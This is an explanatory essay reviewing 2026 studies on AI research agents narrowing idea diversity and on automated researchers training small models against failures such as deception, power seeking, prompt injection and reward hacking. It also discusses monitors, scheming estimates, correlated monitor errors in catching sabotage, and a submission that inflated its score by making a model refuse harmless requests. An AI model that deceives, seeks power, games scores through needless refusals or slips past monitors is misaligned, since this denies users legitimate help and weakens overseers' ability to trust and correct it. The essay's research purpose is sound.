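Tang and Yang (2026) found similar crowding in many sciences. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, they used five agent systems and five language models to generate 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas, from microbial ecology to supply chains. Each run started from five related papers, and all the systems had instructions to be novel.

Tang and Yang converted each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between ideas in the same area. The agents' ideas were 7.5% less spread out than those in human papers (0.554 versus 0.599). This pattern held in eleven of twelve fields, with mathematics the exception. Only 10.5% of the agents' ideas addressed a question that was absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% introduced a new method.

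The agents' ideas also stayed closer to the starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one starting paper. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because authors often cite papers in passing and some of the human papers will have had little to do with the starting topic.

Agent Laboratory prompts its agents to be "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Its ideas were further from the starting papers than any other system's, at 0.382, but they were also the most alike, with a spread of 0.541. The strong demand for novelty seems to have moved the agents further from the papers in much the same direction.

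Most of the models in the study were small, but the strongest, GPT-5.4, produced the narrowest range of ideas. Using several models helps only a little. Ideas from different models in the same area were 0.570 apart on average, still closer together than human papers.

The problem also arises when people separately ask a model for advice. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study in which Claude Haiku suggested one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and paper titles. In two pairs of researchers, both members got nearly the same suggestion, and both pairs' suggestions were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis. Each suggestion was reasonable by itself, and none of the four researchers could have known about the overlap.

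Crowding may depend on the kind of work. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes its agents, which carried out whole empirical studies, as methodologically diverse.

### Proposed remedies

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to choose the suggestions together. Their system writes five candidates for each researcher from a detailed profile and scores how well each one fits. It then picks one per person, subtracting a penalty for similarity to suggestions it has already picked:

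value = fit − 0.2 × similarity to the closest suggestion already picked

Across 95 researchers, the average similarity between a suggestion and its nearest neighbour was 0.704 with simple prompting and 0.608 with the system. The penalty barely reduced fit, which stayed at 99.9% of the score for picking each person's best candidate independently. A language model judged the fit, but 16 experienced researchers also chose the system's sets of suggestions more often than those from simple prompting. Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, produced candidates that fit better but were more alike, so better models may need this kind of selection more.

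A coordinator could assign directions to AARs in the same way, without a person writing the list. But it could choose only among directions the model had already thought of, so it would spread the agents across those directions without adding a discipline the model had failed to retrieve.

Starting many separate copies of a model doesn't solve the problem. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, found that diversity fell sharply when each idea came from a separate session. This is probably because the model starts each session with the same answer, whereas in a longer session it can see what it has already proposed. Giving the model varied personas and practical constraints increased diversity. People working without AI ranked first among all the strategies, and having a person identify the problem and the model solve it ranked second.

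Another approach is to train for variety. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to explore less familiar lines of research. The model's coverage of seven research paradigms rose from 0.738 to 0.943, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. When the researchers removed the random changes of action early in training, the score fell by 0.099.

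Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of agent team in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The team playing experts from different disciplines, which would be the most obvious remedy for a lack of outside ideas, produced the least varied research proposals. It scored 4.65 on a measure of how many effectively different ideas a set contains, compared with 8.08 for a team playing junior researchers. A model judge rated the interdisciplinary proposals higher for quality, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88.

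The experts tended to agree on safe generalities. They were all the same model under different job titles, and each session ended by merging their contributions into a single proposal. In discussions without a hierarchy, agents playing senior researchers produced more varied ideas than those playing juniors, so expertise alone did not narrow the ideas. Agents started with more varied ideas when they wrote them down before reading anyone else's, and they kept disagreeing for longer when split into subgroups.

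## Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures: methods that follow the dominant literature

The agents in the weak-to-strong experiment started with code for a few earlier methods. In an August 2026 study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and two researchers from that experiment, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, had agents survey the published research before proposing anything. The agents worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour: sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating under pressure something the model knows to be false), power seeking (acting covertly or harmfully for an advantage the model doesn't need), jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

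### Reading first, then training

For each failure, four "librarian" agents searched the web and wrote a shared survey. The first covered general safety training methods, the second methods for that particular failure, the third the failure's causes and ways to measure it, and the fourth recent adjacent work. Each entry was a recipe detailed enough for another agent to reproduce the method.

Five AARs running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an AAR read the survey and a leaderboard of all the results, searched the web again and ranked a few candidate methods. It wrote a short paper about its first choice, citing at least five earlier works. After a monitoring agent checked the code, the AAR trained a small open model (two to seven billion parameters) for about 30 minutes, and a separate evaluator scored it. The monitor rejected any method that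 used benchmark questions or text written by the AAR or a larger model, so an AAR could not copy Claude's behaviour into the small model.

The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap closed between the model's score before training and a perfect score. This is similar to performance gap recovered, but the gap is defined differently.

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues scored a method by the geometric mean of the shares of the gaps it closed. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps would score 43%, while the ordinary average would be 63%. A method that failed to improve one of the benchmarks would score zero overall.

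This strictness was meant to exclude methods that improve only the benchmark they were developed on. When a team working on prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model processes) had only one benchmark to improve, its winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third.

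### What the agents achieved

Anthropic reports that the AARs closed 26% to 96% of the gap across the ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. In these audits, the trained models behaved better on almost every failure and conversation length.

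The methods had drawbacks that the scores don't reflect. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but their tests could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten winning methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them.

The winning methods did little or no better in the Petri audit than methods from the middle of the leaderboard. On Petri's ten-point scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference was also small for prompt injection, where the mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1.

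In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data, so the trial barely tested its ability to think of methods.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures, from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the best AAR method beat the best human idea, and the agents needed 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

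The humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas. An AAR whose method improved two benchmarks but not a third could fix it in the next round, while a human whose idea had the same result received a zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. The AARs' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck.

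The size of the AARs' advantage on deception depends on the comparison. Their best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%. But Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues treat the results as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods and people refine them.

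### Where the methods came from

For each failure, most of the AARs settled on one kind of training. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own answers. For example, an AAR might record what the model says when someone asks for the capital of Australia, then train it to give the same answer when the user has just said that the capital is Sydney. The approach builds on 2023 work by Jerry Wei and colleagues.

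On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. A typical pair might contrast asking for more access with taking it secretly. Most of these methods used a version called direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(new_w / old_w) − log(new_l / old_l)])

Here old_w and new_w are the probabilities of the better answer before and after training, and old_l and new_l are the same probabilities for the worse answer. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

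Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. Their explanation fits the fact that the favourite method differed from one failure to another. If Claude simply preferred one technique, it would presumably have used it throughout. The agents also switched from plain fine-tuning to preference optimisation on jailbreaks and concealed uncertainty once the latter performed better.

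But the study's design pushed the agents in the same direction. All four parts of the survey concerned AI safety or nearby machine learning, and every proposal needed citations. The agents could not get help from a stronger model, so a model's own answers were an obvious source of training data, and the 30-minute limit made reinforcement learning impractical. The AARs could also extend one another's code, so one early success could lead to dozens of similar methods. The 98% figure therefore does not mean that dozens of agents independently thought of the same idea.

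The human researchers also followed the literature. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR method both centered on training the model to stand by its own honest answer under pressure, though they differed in the details. The AAR pointed out that a model trained to ignore misleading text might learn to ignore all added text, including legitimate instructions. Its method used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to whether the statement was true.

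Isolating one variable in this way is basic to experimental science, but it was also routine in this study, where 55% of all methods used matched examples. The AAR had improved a known approach with a familiar tool and showed no sign of having searched another discipline.

### Testing the effect of the survey

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run with some of them removed.

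| What the AARs had | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Survey, internet and shared results | 23.3% |
| The same, without shared results | 17.1% |
| Survey and shared results, without internet | 29.4% |
| Shared results only | 20.7% |

Removing the survey from agents that had no internet access lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. If the difference is real, written recipes helped even a model that was probably pretrained on much of this research, which would be expected if retrieval is a weak point. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say that repeated runs of the same condition differed by more than the gaps between these conditions. Agents with every resource did worse than those without the internet, more likely by chance than because web searches hurt them.

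The experiment doesn't test whether the survey caused the convergence, because Chen and colleagues report only the scores for these runs, not how varied the methods were. They also didn't try a survey of another discipline.

### A judge that accepted only novel methods

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues tried to force the agents to avoid standard ideas. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for prior work on each proposed method and approved only those it rated above 60 out of 100 for surprise. A score of 21 to 40 means a combination that a practitioner would predictably try, while 61 to 80 means one that most researchers would not think of.

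The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Some increase was guaranteed because the judge had blocked everything it rated unsurprising. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure they were about as conventional as the unrestricted agents' ideas.

On the benchmarks, the novel methods beat the ordinary ones for sycophancy and matched them for power seeking. In the audits, the novel power-seeking method was much safer than the ordinary one in conversations of every length, but the novel sycophancy method was worse than the ordinary one and barely better than no training. These results show that requiring novelty can lead to a better method, but with only one run for each failure, they don't show how often it will. The sycophancy result also suggests that benchmark scores may be less reliable for unusual methods.

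Ideas borrowed from other fields might have scored poorly with this judge. It was instructed to rate the training mechanism and disregard the novelty of applying a known method to a new problem, which can be what makes a borrowed idea new. The judge could therefore have rejected a useful idea from another field as already known while approving an odd combination of standard machine learning parts.

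### Does a wider search find better methods?

Several results are evidence against a broad range of ideas. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and then, like Wen and colleagues, measured idea diversity with Shannon entropy. Diversity stayed at about half its maximum and fell slightly, while scores kept rising. With eight families, half the maximum is 1.5 bits, equivalent to methods spread evenly across about 2.8 families.

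This is weak evidence, because diversity changed so little that it could hardly explain the rise in scores. The runs also reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter, when the search was slightly more varied. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the exploratory phase is the productive one, but early gains are usually the easiest in any search.

The study's experiments with human directions are more informative. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

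On jailbreaks, the study also compared teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose agents each had a different one, with seven runs of each kind. The teams with five ideas began with 1.9 bits of diversity, or about 3.7 effective families, against 1.5 bits for those that shared an idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, all three kinds were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, though within the margin of error.

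Starting the agents with varied ideas did not help, but the agents did not keep working on different approaches, so the experiment can't show what would have happened if they had. The five ideas also came from alignment researchers working on the same problem under the same rules, so they were much more alike than ideas from five disciplines would be. As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison tests only who sets the direction, since every run began with a survey of human-written research.

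Another experiment supports breadth in a narrower sense. Chen and colleagues restricted some agents working on the sycophancy problem to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. These agents could create almost any training data and proposed more methods than any other group in the comparison, but they closed only 4.5% of the gap.

Other agents could add one more mechanism, a penalty that depends on how far the model's answer probabilities differ from those of a frozen copy of itself. They reached 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions reached 26.4%. These are again single runs, but they suggest that agents can't make up for lacking a suitable mechanism by trying many more variations of the ones they have. The missing mechanism here was standard in machine learning, but the same reasoning would apply if it came from elsewhere.

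### Why directions helped in April but not in August

In the weak-to-strong study, supplying research directions led to faster progress and higher final scores. Clark wrote at the time that the real question was when machines could propose their own directions effectively. Wen and colleagues wondered whether choosing good directions requires research taste or just diversity. In the August study, neither an experienced researcher's idea nor a set of five different ideas made a difference.

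| | Weak-to-strong study, April | Ten-failures study, August |
|---|---|---|
| State of the problem | Best human-tuned score was 0.23 | Widely studied failures with published remedies |
| Preparation | Code for earlier methods | Survey with detailed recipes |
| Direction | A few vague words | A researcher's full proposal |
| Comparison | One team with directions, one without | 30 runs with a human idea and 30 without, plus seven runs of each of three kinds of team |
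| Effect of directions | Faster progress and a higher score | No improvement |

How well existing methods work is probably an important part of the explanation. If a published approach already works well, a team loses little when everyone refines it. On the weak-to-strong problem, the known methods were poor, so agents that all chose self-training may have missed something much better. If so, breadth and outside ideas matter most on problems where a field has made little progress.

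The surveys may also have had some of the same effect as the directions in April, because they gave every agent a range of options. The form of the direction differed too, since the August agents first had to implement a detailed proposal faithfully. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, specific ideas had already worked less well than vague directions, although Claude had written those specific ideas.

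The agents had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, and the newer model may be better at choosing its own direction. The difference between the April and August results could also be mostly chance, because the April result comes from only one team of each kind, while the August comparison used many more runs.

Neither study told its agents to search other disciplines. The August agents were also at level 0 of the prompting scale for other fields, and their reading list directed them towards their own. Their convergence is good evidence that such agents will not look in other fields by default, but it can't show whether they would find anything useful there if asked.

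### Work that no program can score

Agents in both studies had a score to improve. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that some of the most important alignment work has no such score, and that automating it could produce convincing but badly mistaken conclusions even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

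They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for deciding. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is systematically wrong, because training an agent on human approval then teaches it to repeat the errors.

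Bowkis and colleagues' main example is deciding whether a new model is safe to deploy. A developer needs to estimate the probability that the model is scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't test this by giving the model a chance to do serious damage, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. They then have to judge how much each substitute reveals about scheming and combine the results into one estimate.

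Another hard-to-supervise task is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether it is broad enough. Anyone claiming that alignment research had missed an idea would have to make that judgement. The ten-failures study shows how a blind spot could persist. An Opus 4.8 agent listed the families of methods from a literature review, and the diversity scores depended on that list. The scores could show that agents were neglecting a listed family, but not that the list lacked a whole discipline.

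Combining results is hard because their errors can be correlated, like those of the critics in Gwern's loop. Three tests that each miss a scheming model 10% of the time would all miss it once in a thousand cases if their errors were independent, but once in ten if a shared false assumption makes them fail in the same cases. Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect more correlation among agents that share weights, training data and training processes.

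They give other reasons why agents' errors may be harder to catch than people's. Training for human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer expects, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Later, agents may use arguments that people cannot follow.

The paper contains no experiment and does not measure how correlated agents' errors are. Tang and Yang's finding that different models produce similar research ideas gives its argument some support, though similar ideas don't necessarily have the same flaws. Bowkis and colleagues also focus on much more capable future systems, for which there is no direct evidence yet.

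### What this means for an unfamiliar idea

An invented example shows how these problems could affect a transfer. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by trapping animals twice. If they mark 50 animals the first time and catch 40 the second, of which 20 have marks, they estimate a population of 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. An AAR proposes using this method to estimate how much sabotage two AI monitors have missed. One monitor catches 50 incidents and the other 40, with 20 in common. Together they have caught 70 of an estimated 100 incidents, so they have missed an estimated 30.

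The formula assumes the two monitors' catches are independent. If both monitors are copies of one model, they will tend to catch the same obvious incidents. Suppose there are still 100 incidents, but the monitors have 36 catches in common. Together they have caught 54, and the formula gives a total of about 56, implying that they missed two incidents when they missed 46.

An alignment researcher could check the arithmetic without thinking to question the assumption, while an ecologist would question it at once but might not know that the monitors were copies. Another AAR has the advantage of having learned about both subjects. But if it is a copy of the AAR that overlooked the problem, it may well overlook it too, so its approval adds less than a second opinion from someone with different training.

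Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good idea. Bowkis and colleagues note that whole fields have rejected well-supported ideas, and that science usually recovers because later experiments expose the error. They doubt that alignment can rely on this, since researchers might discover the error only after someone has deployed a dangerous model. Alignment researchers could therefore fail to accept a good idea from another field in time.

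Still, correlated errors are also a reason to want outside ideas. A safety argument from another discipline may depend on different assumptions, and so may hold when existing arguments fail. But it again takes judgement to establish that the assumptions really are different.

### Handing over the problems that programs can score

Wen and colleagues reply that agents could help even before anyone solves these difficulties. If agents can work on well-specified problems, researchers have more time for vaguer ones, which need human judgement more. This could include examining unfamiliar ideas.

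Chen and colleagues take a similar position and cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing failures that have benchmarks. In the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the other version, they refer more cautiously to benchmarks and evaluations specified in advance. This wording is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded some of the answers.

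Choosing what to measure can take considerable judgement. In a week-long run that targeted ten safety problems at once on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner. It scored so high partly because it made the model refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this shortcut and set up a check that rejected the submission.

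The reply is strongest where such checks exist. In the ten-failures study, a person could sort the 1,601 methods mostly by score and read only the ten winners. Without a trusted score, reading all of them at ten minutes each would take about 267 hours, and ten minutes probably isn't enough for a method that depends on an assumption from ecology.
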